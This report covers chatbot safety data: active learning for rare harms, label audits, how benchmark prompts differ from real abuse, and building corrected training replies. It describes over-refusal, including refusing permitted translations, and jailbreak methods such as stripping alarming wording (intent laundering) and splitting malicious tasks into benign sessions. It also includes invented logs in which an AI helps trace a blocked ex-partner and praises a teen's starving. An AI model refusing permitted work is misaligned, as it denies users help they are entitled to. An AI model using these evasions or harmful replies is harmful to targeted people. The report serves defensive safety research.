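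The team also needs a rough estimate of how often the failure occurs. The number of cases found by a mood search is a poor guide because it depends on how often users notice the failure and get upset. The team should instead write a definition of the failure and apply it to a random sample of traffic, correcting for the judge's errors. A very rare failure may not appear in the sample. If the possible harm is severe, as with code that destroys data, the team should start on a fix before it has an estimate.

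Finally, one person or group has to own the problem, chosen according to its cause. The training team should handle invented progress reports, and the engineers who maintain a tool should handle cases where it reports success without acting. If the Model Spec doesn't make clear what the model should have done, its writers need to decide. The gift-card case may belong to the staff who enforce the usage policy, since Sheahan treats a user's attempt to mislead someone as human misuse. If missing records prevent a diagnosis, someone should be responsible for adding them to future logs. The owner should receive the reproduced case as a test and keep the problem open until the deployed version passes it repeatedly.

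## Choosing which conversations to label when harmful ones are rare

A random sample of traffic can show how common a failure is, but it contains very few examples of a rare one. A team needs hundreds of confirmed cases to train a moderation classifier to recognise self-harm, and finding them by reading random conversations is too slow. Markov and colleagues therefore use the current classifier to select much of what people label next, which is the core of active learning.

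### The selection loop

Each round starts with a large random pool of production traffic. Software masks possible personal data, and the latest classifier scores every text in eight categories of harm. Scoring takes little compute, so the pool can be hundreds of times larger than the batch people will label. The system then fills the batch using three methods in parallel.

The random route picks from the whole pool, which keeps part of the training data similar to ordinary traffic. The classifier is therefore still trained on the recipes, code and essays that it should not flag. The random route is also the only one likely to pick a harmful text that the classifier labels safe.

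The high-score route picks at random among texts that score above a threshold in some category. This keeps rare categories from going a round without new examples. It also collects false alarms, and the classifier learns from their corrected labels what it has been flagging by mistake.

Uncertainty sampling picks the texts with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. A song lyric about cutting might score 0.5, and a person's label for it helps the classifier learn how to treat similar texts. This keeps the team from labeling only obvious cases.

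The system then pools the picks and groups them by metadata, which Markov and colleagues don't specify. Each group's share of the batch is proportional to the square root of its size. If the groups were customers' applications, one with 10,000 picks and one with 100 would share the batch in a ratio of 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1, so one busy application could not crowd out the rest. People label the batch, and the team retrains the classifier and repeats the process, changing the mix of routes as traffic shifts or as particular categories need work.

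The loop needs an initial classifier, but public datasets contained little on self-harm to train one. OpenAI therefore had GPT-3 write examples from a template that varied details such as the narrator, the time of the event and the spelling quality. The template also excluded the phrase "self-harm", presumably so that the classifier wouldn't rely on that phrase alone.

### What the loop saves

Markov and colleagues compared their active learning loop with random sampling. Both methods started from 6,000 labelled public examples and ran for three rounds. In each round, the current model scored 500,000 production samples, and about 2,000 of them were labelled and added to the training set. About 40% of the samples that active learning selected belonged in at least one undesired category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones.

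| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |

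To find 500 self-harm examples, a team would have to label about 556,000 random texts if 0.09% of them are examples (500 / 0.0009), but about 27,000 chosen texts if 1.85% are (500 / 0.0185). At 30 seconds per label, that is roughly 4,600 hours of work compared with 225.

The ratios for the rarest categories are rough. If each method produced about 6,000 labels, the random sample included only about five examples of self-harm and two of threatening hate, so a few more or fewer would have changed the ratios a lot. The 0.09% self-harm rate is also more than double the 0.04% that the same paper gives for user prompts. At 0.04%, the random method would need 1.25 million labels.

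Active learning also left most of the self-harm examples in the pool. At a rate of 0.09%, 500,000 texts contain about 450 self-harm examples, and a batch of 2,000 at 1.85% contains 37. The batch had to cover eight categories, so a team interested only in self-harm could probably find more.

### What production labels add

Finding more harmful texts is useful only if the classifier improves. Markov and colleagues measured improvement with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve plots precision against recall at every classifier threshold, and the area under it is the average precision across all levels of recall (*Resolving power*, 2023). A perfect classifier scores 1. Random guessing scores the share of positive cases, according to *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020), so for self-harm at a prevalence of 0.09% it would score 0.0009.

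On a finite test set, analysts often estimate the area by going down the list from the highest score and averaging the precision at each harmful item:

AUPRC ≈ (1/P) × Σ precision at the rank of each harmful item

where P is the number of harmful items. Take 1,000 conversations, two of them harmful. A classifier that ranks these two 1st and 10th has a precision of 1/1 at one and 2/10 at the other, for an average of 0.6. A classifier that ranks them 5th and 10th scores 0.2. Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one. It gives 0.996 and 0.994 here, which almost hides the difference a reviewer would notice at the top of the list.

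AUPRC can mislead too. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can unduly favour improvements for groups where positive cases are more common. A team that relied on AUPRC alone might keep improving detection in English while neglecting a language with fewer known cases.

The table gives AUPRC on production traffic for classifiers trained on three datasets. The smallest has about 90,000 public examples, the next adds 69,000 synthetic ones, and the largest also adds 60,000 labelled production samples.

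| Category | Public | Public and synthetic | Public, synthetic and production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
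| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

For self-harm, synthetic data raised the score by 0.023 and production labels raised it by another 0.535. The amount of data cannot explain the difference, because the synthetic set was the larger addition. The exact scores are less certain, because the validation set had about 5,500 production samples and, if OpenAI drew them at random, only about five involved self-harm. But production labels raised the score in every category, which would be unlikely if the gains were noise.

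Synthetic data helped most where it corrected a specific mistake. Earlier classifiers had treated the words "black women" as hateful, so the team wrote sentences that attached the same insult to groups of people and to objects such as a "black blanket". These trained the classifier to recognize that neither the insult nor the group alone amounts to hate. Performance fell when the team added twice as many synthetic examples as labelled ones and took each synthetic example's label from the prompt instead of from a person.

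Unlabelled traffic can supply part of the gain. In another version, the team used 100,000 unlabelled production texts to train the classifier to represent public and production text in similar ways. This raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281 when the classifier had only public labels, but added just 0.011 once it had production labels.

### Checking the labels

When nearly every text is harmless, simple agreement is a poor measure of an annotator's work. Someone who marked 1,000 random texts as free of self-harm without reading them would be right about 999 times. For each category, OpenAI's auditors instead checked 10 texts that annotators had labelled as undesired and 10 that the model had scored above 0.5. They could find false alarms in the first group and cases that the annotators had missed in the second.

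The auditors then treated their own labels as correct and calculated the annotators' F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The annotator who never marks self-harm gets an F1 of 0. But twenty texts can reveal only large problems, and the audit cannot catch a harmful text that both the annotator and the model label as safe.

To find other errors, the team regularly split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. They flagged every text where the model's prediction differed from the label, and auditors checked a random portion of the flagged texts. If more than 30% of those were mislabelled, annotators labelled all the flagged texts again. This method works for scattered mistakes but can miss consistent ones. If annotators consistently misread sarcasm, for example, both models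 will learn the error and their predictions will match the wrong labels.

Regular calibration sessions deal with that kind of error. In these sessions, OpenAI's team discussed ambiguous cases and annotators' disagreements with its auditors, then used the decisions to clarify definitions and add examples. Subcategories also helped by letting annotators separate a threat against a group from news commentary that quotes such a threat.

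A classifier can learn the wrong rule even from correctly labeled examples. Of 21 training examples containing "all immigrants.", 17 were hateful, and the classifier learned to treat the phrase itself as hate. To find such shortcuts, the team deleted words from each flagged text for as long as the score stayed high, which cut the average length from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, and the rest revealed faults in the classifier, such as giving higher scores to text with full stops.

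### Language models as labellers

Language models can now do much of the labelling. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal model that reads a written policy and decides how it applies to a text. OpenAI trained it by rewarding decisions that matched those of human experts. To update the policy, staff edit the document instead of collecting thousands of new labels.

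According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better than the public versions of this model. On a hard internal test, in which a text counts as correct only if the model applies every policy correctly, Safety Reasoner scored 52.2% and the larger public model 46.3%. Safety reasoning also uses a lot of compute, up to 16% of the total in some recent launches. For self-harm and biology, OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers with high recall to select what Safety Reasoner checks, so any case they miss never reaches it.

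*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model labels for hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. About 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2 cost $28, and 3,800 from crowdworkers cost $316. For three of the four base models, classifiers trained on the GPT-5.2 labels did better on a separate set of human labels. GPT-5.2 first judged whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. When a single question combined the two, it tended to label any negative comment about immigration as hostile.

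Active learning did not reliably beat random sampling in this study. This is consistent with OpenAI's results because the two studies sampled from very different pools. Here, another language model had already filtered 278,000 comments down to the 26,000 about immigration, and GPT-5.2 labeled more than a fifth of these hostile. Random sampling finds plenty of examples at that rate. Such a filter can replace much of the active learning if it discards few harmful texts. A check of 500 discarded comments found no hostile ones, but it relied on GPT-5.2's labels.

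Selecting conversations by classifier uncertainty may also work less well when the classifier is trained on a model's labels. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels made 11–30% of their errors with confidence above 0.90, compared with 2–14% for those trained on human labels. A team that reviews only conversations with scores near 0.5 would miss these errors.

### Choosing by diversity or disagreement

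Choosing texts with scores near 0.5 can also produce a batch of near-identical texts, so newer methods try to select a more varied set. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe one that Google uses for advertisements. A language model labels a huge pool of ads, for instance as clickbait or harmless. Software clusters the two groups separately and, where their clusters overlap, finds neighbouring ads with opposite labels. It sends these pairs to experts, giving priority to pairs that cover more of the data.

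Google measured the results with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Google trained a model with 3.25 billion parameters on 100,000 crowdsourced labels and, separately, on 250 to 450 expert labels. It measured the model's agreement with experts using kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On an easier task, kappa was 0.36 with the crowdsourced labels and 0.56 with the expert labels. On a harder task, it was 0.23 and 0.38. A model about half the size gained almost nothing from using expert labels instead of crowdsourced ones.

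These experiments used 220 to 400 times fewer labels. The larger figure in the title refers to bigger production models, for which Google gives no detailed results. Besides changing the selection method, the experiments replaced crowdworkers with experts and raised the share of positive examples from about 5% to 40%. The test ads came from the same selection process, so the scores measure performance on confusing ads rather than ordinary ones. Krause and Chang found that expert labels reliably beat crowdsourced ones only when the experts agreed with each other at a kappa above 0.8, and on the harder task their kappa was 0.78.

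*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Fuxman, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes another Google system that saves labels. A language model reviews one representative ad per cluster, and the system applies that decision to the rest. The method suits ads because they often come in near-copies. Conversations vary more, and one wrong decision could mislabel a whole cluster.

Selecting for diversity alone is a poor way to find rare cases. *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (2026) tested searches for rare categories of images. After 25 rounds, two methods that try to pick images representing the whole collection had found less than 4% of the rare images, about the same as random sampling. Choosing the most ambiguous images found 61%. A batch that represented a chatbot's traffic would likewise consist almost entirely of harmless conversations. Markov and colleagues didn't test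 diversity sampling because it required too much computation.

A team can also label the conversations on which two detectors disagree. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did this with 20,000 conversations from Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. An LLM judge read each conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's safety classifier had not.

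Clinicians confirmed 80 of the 344 flagged conversations they reviewed, or 23%, whereas a random sample of 600 conversations contained six cases, or 1%. The classifier had missed all 80, which makes them especially useful for training. Ash itself had given crisis resources in 77 of them. For the first 10,000 conversations, one flag across four readings was enough to send a case to clinicians, and they confirmed 16%. They could not sustain that volume, so the team required three flags for the rest, and the confirmed share rose to 51%.

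### Training and tuning on live traffic

Ash's classifier learned from real usage. For dangers such as nuclear weapons, where genuine attempts are rare and some of the expertise is classified, developers have started with synthetic examples and used live traffic to find the classifier's errors. Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear risks with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. On hundreds of synthetic prompts, it detected 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. On real Claude traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarised flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless.

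The clean test result was weaker evidence than it looks, because even 300 harmless prompts without a false alarm would be compatible with a false-positive rate of about 1%. On ordinary traffic, that rate would produce more false alarms than reviewers could handle. A company can measure such low rates by running a classifier on real conversations before allowing it to block anything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports doing this with Anthropic's newer jailbreak defences, which flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

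### Harm that the classifier scores near zero

Neither the high-score route nor the uncertainty route will pick a kind of harmful text that the classifier scores near zero. *DEUCE* (2025) traces this problem, known as the missed cluster effect, to a 2006 study of text classification. When the first labelled examples all come from one cluster, the classifier becomes confident that everything elsewhere is harmless. *AnchorAL* (2024) explains that active learning then keeps refining the boundary it has already found and can use up its labelling budget before it finds another cluster.

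A user of the chatbot Ash explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of risk, and later wrote only in that code. Ash interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources, but the classifier did not flag the messages.

Labeling random conversations rarely fixes a classifier that misses one kind of harmful conversation. Suppose a tenth of self-harm conversations use slang that the classifier scores near zero. If self-harm conversations make up 0.04% of the total, one conversation in 25,000 is about self-harm and uses this slang. If a third of each batch of 2,000 conversations is chosen at random, the team will see one about every 37 rounds.

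The usual measures can also hide the gap. If the classifier finds 95% of the other self-harm conversations and none of those in slang, its true recall is 85.5%. But a test set that the team collected with the same classifier would contain almost no slang, so measured recall would be close to 95%. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) warns that even a complete test set gives only an overall figure and doesn't show which parts of a rare class the search has found. Starting from a keyword search makes the problem worse, because the first examples come only from people who used those words.

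The team therefore needs some candidates that the classifier did not choose. These can come from an LLM judge, as they did for Ash, or from user reports, red-team prompts and searches for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. Each source will miss some harmful conversations, but it is unlikely to miss exactly the same ones as the classifier.

### Why the selected set cannot measure prevalence

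In OpenAI's experiment, 40% of the selected set was undesired, compared with 3.4% of the random sample, so anyone who mistook the selected set for ordinary traffic would have greatly overestimated the rate. Analysts can correct for uneven selection if they know each item's chance of being chosen and no item's chance is zero. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampling design at Pinterest that meets both conditions. A route that always takes the scores nearest 0.5 gives most conversations no chance of being chosen, so weighting cannot correct its sample. The team should record which route chose each text and keep the random ones separate for estimates. It should also set the classifier's threshold on random traffic, because a classifier trained on so many harmful examples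 may score ordinary conversations too high.

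## How harmful requests from real users differ from test prompts

Most published safety tests use prompts that people or models wrote for the purpose, rather than harmful conversations from a company's logs. These test prompts differ from users' requests in topic, wording and length, and a model can do well on one kind while failing on the other.

### Where harmful prompts come from

Companies hire red-teamers, often outside experts, to attack a model before release. In 2024, OpenAI asked red-teamers to look for new risks in GPT-4o and stress-test its safeguards, in areas including violence, self-harm and illegal erotic content. Academic researchers more often use fixed benchmarks, published lists of prompts that let anyone compare models on the same test. AdvBench has 520 prompts and HarmBench has 400. Language models can also write prompts in bulk, as they did for WildJailbreak, which contains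 plainly harmful requests and versions of them disguised with jailbreak tactics.

Model-written prompts are so easy to produce that they can easily outnumber the rest of a dataset. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) pools 69,454 harmful requests from public datasets, and 70% of them come from WildJailbreak, a collection of model-written prompts. AdvBench and HarmBench together supply 876. A detector trained on this pool without reweighting would mostly learn patterns specific to WildJailbreak.

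| | Real users | Human red-teamers | AdvBench and HarmBench | WildJailbreak (model-written) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Whatever users want | Risks the developer wants tested | Harms the researchers listed | Follow the plain requests it starts from |
| Explicitness | Open and disguised | Open and disguised | Mostly open | Open and disguised |
| Length | A few words to whole documents | Varies | 6–39 tokens in HarmBench | 18–614 tokens when disguised |
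| Turns | Often one, sometimes dozens | Often several | One | One |
| Language | Many | Depends on whom the developer hires | English | English |
| Unclear intent | Common | Possible | Left out of HarmBench | Includes harmless look-alikes |
| Repetition | Shared templates and scripts | Attempts build on each other | Many near-copies in AdvBench | Variants of the same requests |

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports an average length of 18 tokens for HarmBench prompts and 142 for WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests. Real prompts can be far longer. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) examined the 200 longest of 2.3 million WildChat prompts and found mostly jailbreak attempts, coding requests and writing tasks with large blocks of pasted text. It then excluded all prompts over 7,000 characters. That was reasonable for its purpose, but a team studying harmful requests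 would lose many jailbreaks this way.

A benchmark of single messages also cannot show whether a long exchange gradually draws a model into bad behaviour. In ShareChat, Yan and colleagues found that conversations with more toxic user messages had more toxic replies, on every product they measured. This correlation doesn't show whether the user or the model was toxic first. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks do cover longer exchanges, in several languages.

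### Topics depend on the product

HarmBench used GPT-4 to condense the usage policies of major AI companies into guidelines, and its requests were then written to violate laws or norms. In WildChat's conversations with real users, flagged messages are mostly sexual, whereas the phrases that recur most in AdvBench and HarmBench concern crimes such as hacking and identity theft.

Companion chatbots attract different behaviour again. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *RICoTA*, used 609 conversations with Luda, a Korean chatbot that played a female college student. Users had posted screenshots of them on a fan forum. Korean speakers had already labelled what each user was trying to do:

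| Purpose | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Casual chat, no test | 300 |
| Testing the technology | 109 |
| Drawing out views on social issues | 70 |
| Dating simulation or "taming" | 59 |
| Hate speech or harassment | 51 |
| Extracting private information | 20 |

"Taming" means treating the chatbot Luda as a sexual object and training it to respond as the user likes. A list of forbidden questions would not test for this, because the harm develops through the relationship. Counts of posted conversations don't show how common taming was among Luda's users, since people chose which ones to post.

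Choi and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to identify each user's purpose. It was right 38% of the time, while always answering "no test" would have been right 49% of the time. GPT-4 too often labelled casual conversation as a test, which would cause false alarms if a company used such a model to search its logs. The human labellers agreed only moderately with each other, and newer models may do better.

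### Detectors that missed real prompts

In an early study, *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that a detector can transfer badly from one source to another. They collected 10,166 opening messages that people sent to a public demo of Vicuna in March and April 2023, and labelled 7.1% as toxic and 1.75% as jailbreak attempts. They then tested existing detectors. They also trained RoBERTa, a small language model, once on six older toxicity datasets combined and once on half of their own data.

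| Detector | Precision | Recall | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| Perspective, a filter for online comments | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| RoBERTa trained on six older datasets | 50.2% | 37.2% | 5.1% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

Most older datasets came from social media, where people state their views directly. Chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a toxic request can sound friendly. OpenAI's recall may also be low partly because it defines harmful content more narrowly than the researchers did.

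The last row probably overstates the benefit of training on real prompts. The training and test messages came from the same website in the same two weeks, so copies of one popular jailbreak could appear in both. Nearly all the messages were in English because the researchers removed the few in other languages. They also used Perspective to mark 4,668 messages as non-toxic without anyone reading them, after a trial in which this shortcut missed one of 48 toxic messages. The detectors in the table are long out of date, but a team moving a detector to a new product still needs to test it on that product's conversations.

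### How much refusals depend on alarming words

Benchmark prompts usually state their harmful purpose outright. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) tested how much this affects benchmark results. They work at Labelbox, which sells data for training and evaluating AI.

Golchin and Wetter first used a language model to score how similar the prompts within each benchmark were, with identical texts scoring 1. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's prompts were near-identical to another prompt. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large set of school mathematics problems. They then kept one prompt from each group of near-copies, using a threshold of 0.9, which left 207 of AdvBench's 520 prompts. All 200 of the HarmBench prompts they used passed this filter.

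They then removed the overtly alarming wording while keeping the harmful aim, and gave both versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The average attack success rate, meaning the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer, rose sharply on all three benchmarks they tried:

| Benchmark | Original wording | Alarming wording removed |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
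| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

A language model graded the answers, but occasional grading errors could not explain increases this large. The rewrites changed more than the alarming words, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of vocabulary. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI agents that operate phones. The agents refused openly malicious tasks, such as insulting or threatening someone, far more often than covert ones such as fraud.

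Golchin and Wetter also argue that real attackers rarely use such overt language, but they base this on earlier research. Their own results show that a model's refusals on AdvBench are poor evidence that it will refuse the same requests in milder words. They measured only benchmark prompts and looked at no user logs, so their results don't show how often attackers choose milder words.

Some real abusers openly say what they do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which some workers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". A test set therefore needs both plain and disguised requests.

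### What serious abusers ask for

The same scam network asked ChatGPT to update its fake dating website, analyse its accounts, write daily reports on its victims and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. Another group posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to scams, and most often asked for translations of messages to and from victims. In a hypothetical case, a scammer and a man with a sick wife abroad both ask a chatbot to translate "I miss you. The clinic needs the deposit by Friday." The chatbot could not tell them apart from the request alone.

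OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests that look innocent but could be used for harm, such as translation, code changes and website building. The hackers in the report mostly made requests like these because OpenAI's models refused clearly malicious ones. OpenAI looks for patterns in what these users do over time rather than judging single prompts. It also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out, so a classifier that flagged every scam message might catch more potential victims than scammers.

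Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian operator who built phishing and surveillance tools by splitting the work into "individually benign" web-development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the operator spread the work over small sessions. A test of those ten requests would have scored Claude at 90% and missed the approach that worked better. A group in Yemen developing guided weapons also divided its work so that no single session revealed the full purpose.

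Routine office work appears repeatedly in these reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) lists internal reporting among the activities of both the Russian and the Iranian influence operations it covers.

The best figures on hackers come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year. Two-thirds of the users sought help developing malware, while 6.5% used the model to move through a network they had already broken into. About 80% misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so tests that consist of one chat message are a poor guide to their behaviour. The highest-risk users "often appear ordinary" in the type and number of techniques they use, but they differ from other users in how they get the AI to carry out a whole operation.

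Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as notable rather than typical. The figures therefore cannot show what share of all misuse looks ordinary. The reports mostly summarise requests instead of publishing them, so outsiders cannot measure how long the requests are or analyse their wording.

### Real harmful prompts that nobody has found

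The known harmful prompts from real users are a biased sample, which is the main problem in comparing sources. A classifier caught most of them, and the public ones come from people who agreed to have their conversations logged.

The toxic WildChat test in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* is an example of the first problem. For each category of harm, OpenAI took the 200 conversations whose last user message had the highest moderation score. The conversations are real, but their harm was the easiest for the classifier to detect. In ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation service caught fewer than 12% of the toxic messages. A dataset built from its flags would have left out the rest, many of which were probably less explicit. Real users may therefore write less explicitly than such datasets suggest.

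Collecting chats only from people who consent creates a separate bias. OpenAI expects that the chats people voluntarily shared for WildChat do not represent more sensitive uses. Even a company's private logs omit what abusers do on other services. For example, one user asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI's logs contain the refused request but not any prompts the group may have sent to other models.

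*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other and less than 0.06 to the real queries. Most of the real queries were harmless, so a large gap is unsurprising. Kaur acknowledges that the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to check.

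Labelling a random sample of traffic reduces the first bias but does nothing about users who avoid the service or hide what they want.

### Choosing prompts for a purpose

Random production traffic is the right source for estimating rates and for training detectors on how users write. Fixed benchmarks suit quick comparisons between models. A model that complies with many AdvBench requests has an obvious problem, but one that refuses them all may still fail on requests with milder wording. Researchers should merge near-duplicate prompts before calculating a score.

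Model-written prompts are useful when a team needs many controlled variations. WildJailbreak includes 78,710 harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, which can reveal over-refusal. HarmBench excludes requests with plausible innocent uses, so it cannot test how a model handles unclear intent.

Model-written text can sometimes replace real text without changing the result. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) compared 184 harmful posts from the forum 4chan with rewrites by language models and found no significant difference in its tests. But the models were rewriting real posts, and the tests put harmful text inside harmless tasks, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model could invent the range of harmful requests that users make.

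Human red-teamers are most valuable for finding new attacks, since they can change their approach after each reply. They are also essential for testing against rare catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build a biological weapon. A company's logs may contain very few genuine attempts, and the company can't wait for one to find out whether its safeguards work. Experts have to write realistic requests and check whether the answers would help an attacker.

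A large benchmark is a poor substitute. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a share p of such prompts, its chance of passing a test of n independent prompts without a single failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails on one in 1,000 prompts would pass a test the size of AdvBench without a single failure 59% of the time. If near-copies add no information and only 207 prompts count, it would pass 81% of the time. To reduce the chance of passing to 5%, a team would need about 3,000 different prompts, or about 300,000 if the model fails on one in 100,000.

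A skilled attack can provide much stronger evidence than a benchmark prompt. In Kaur's illustration, an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were, because an unsafe model resists 10% of the time and a safe one 90%. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a model failure to provide equally strong evidence that the model's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000.

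The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the previous replies. A company also has to run the campaign against a model it knows has the dangerous ability, to measure how often the campaign succeeds. Kaur says companies routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate, and without it outsiders cannot judge how much a failed campaign proves.

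## Turning flagged conversations into training examples

Before a model can learn from a flagged conversation, someone has to work out what the right reply was, write it, and add enough contrasting examples to keep the model from overgeneralizing.

### Confirming the flag and cutting the record

A reviewer first checks the flag against the written policy. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI says a low score on one safety test came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content. The company's policies allow such translations, so the grader had marked acceptable replies as failures. A team that used refusals as the target replies for those conversations would have trained the model to refuse permitted requests.

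An engineer then ends the record just before the first faulty reply, as with the lamp shop's conversation. The engineer also removes the later messages because they respond to something the new model should never write.

The table follows four invented conversations through this process. The last one is from Tomas, the 16-year-old goalkeeper.

| Kind of failure | What the user wrote | Logged reply | Corrected reply |
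|---|---|---|---|
| Under-refusal | A man's former partner has moved and blocked him. He gives her gym and number plate and asks for her new address. | Lists ways to trace her | Declines to help find her and explains that a solicitor can deal with any legal business between them |
| Over-refusal | A landlady asks for a translation of a threatening letter from a former tenant. | Refuses because the letter contains threats | Translates the whole letter and suggests keeping the original |
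| Factual error | A student asks when the bridge in Eastmere opened, then reports the answer as wrong. | States that it opened in 1931 | Gives the right year, 1913, or admits to not knowing it |
| Mishandled distress | Tomas has hardly eaten since his coach dropped him. | Praises his discipline and offers a low-calorie meal plan | Gives no plan, asks whether he feels faint, and urges him to eat something and tell a parent or doctor today |

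### Deciding what the reply should have been

The policy settles the first two cases. OpenAI's models, for instance, must not help locate other people's private information, so the man's reasons for wanting the address don't matter. The landlady's request is for a translation, which is allowed.

Tomas's age affects the decision. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI applies stricter rules on eating disorders to users it believes are under 18.

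In the bridge case, the reviewer has to look up the date, since the student could be mistaken. The best correction then depends on how often the model gets the date right on its own. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection taught a model to admit ignorance. An earlier version of the model answered each question many times. If most of its responses admitted ignorance and the rest were wrong, Reflection trained on an admission of ignorance. If most were correct and the rest admitted ignorance, Reflection trained on a correct answer. By the same logic, the team should train on "1913" only if the model often produces that year itself. Otherwise the example may teach it to state dates it can't reliably recall.

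Reviewers should record which policy clause they applied, so the team can find and rewrite the affected examples when the policy changes. A refusal that was right under last year's rules may be an over-refusal now.

### Writing the reply

People write the best replies to sensitive conversations, but they work slowly. For its 2025 work on distress, OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts. Tomas's case would need someone with similar expertise, because a well-meant reply about calories could make an eating disorder worse.

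A model can write most of the others if it is given the policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's version. Engineers add the relevant policy to the user's prompt and tell a reasoning model to consult it. A second model, also given the policy, discards unsafe answers. Engineers then pair each remaining answer and its reasoning with the original prompt, leaving out the policy, so that the trained model learns to recall and apply rules it will not be shown in use.

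A model can also repair an existing reply. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a procedure for removing hallucinations, which are statements the model makes up. GPT-4 lists the hallucinations in a reply, rewrites the reply without them, and checks the new version. If the check finds none, the old and new replies form a training pair. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times. Since GPT-4 does both the writing and the checking, a false statement that it consistently classifies as true will remain in the reply. At least a sample of the replies should be checked by a person or against a separate source.

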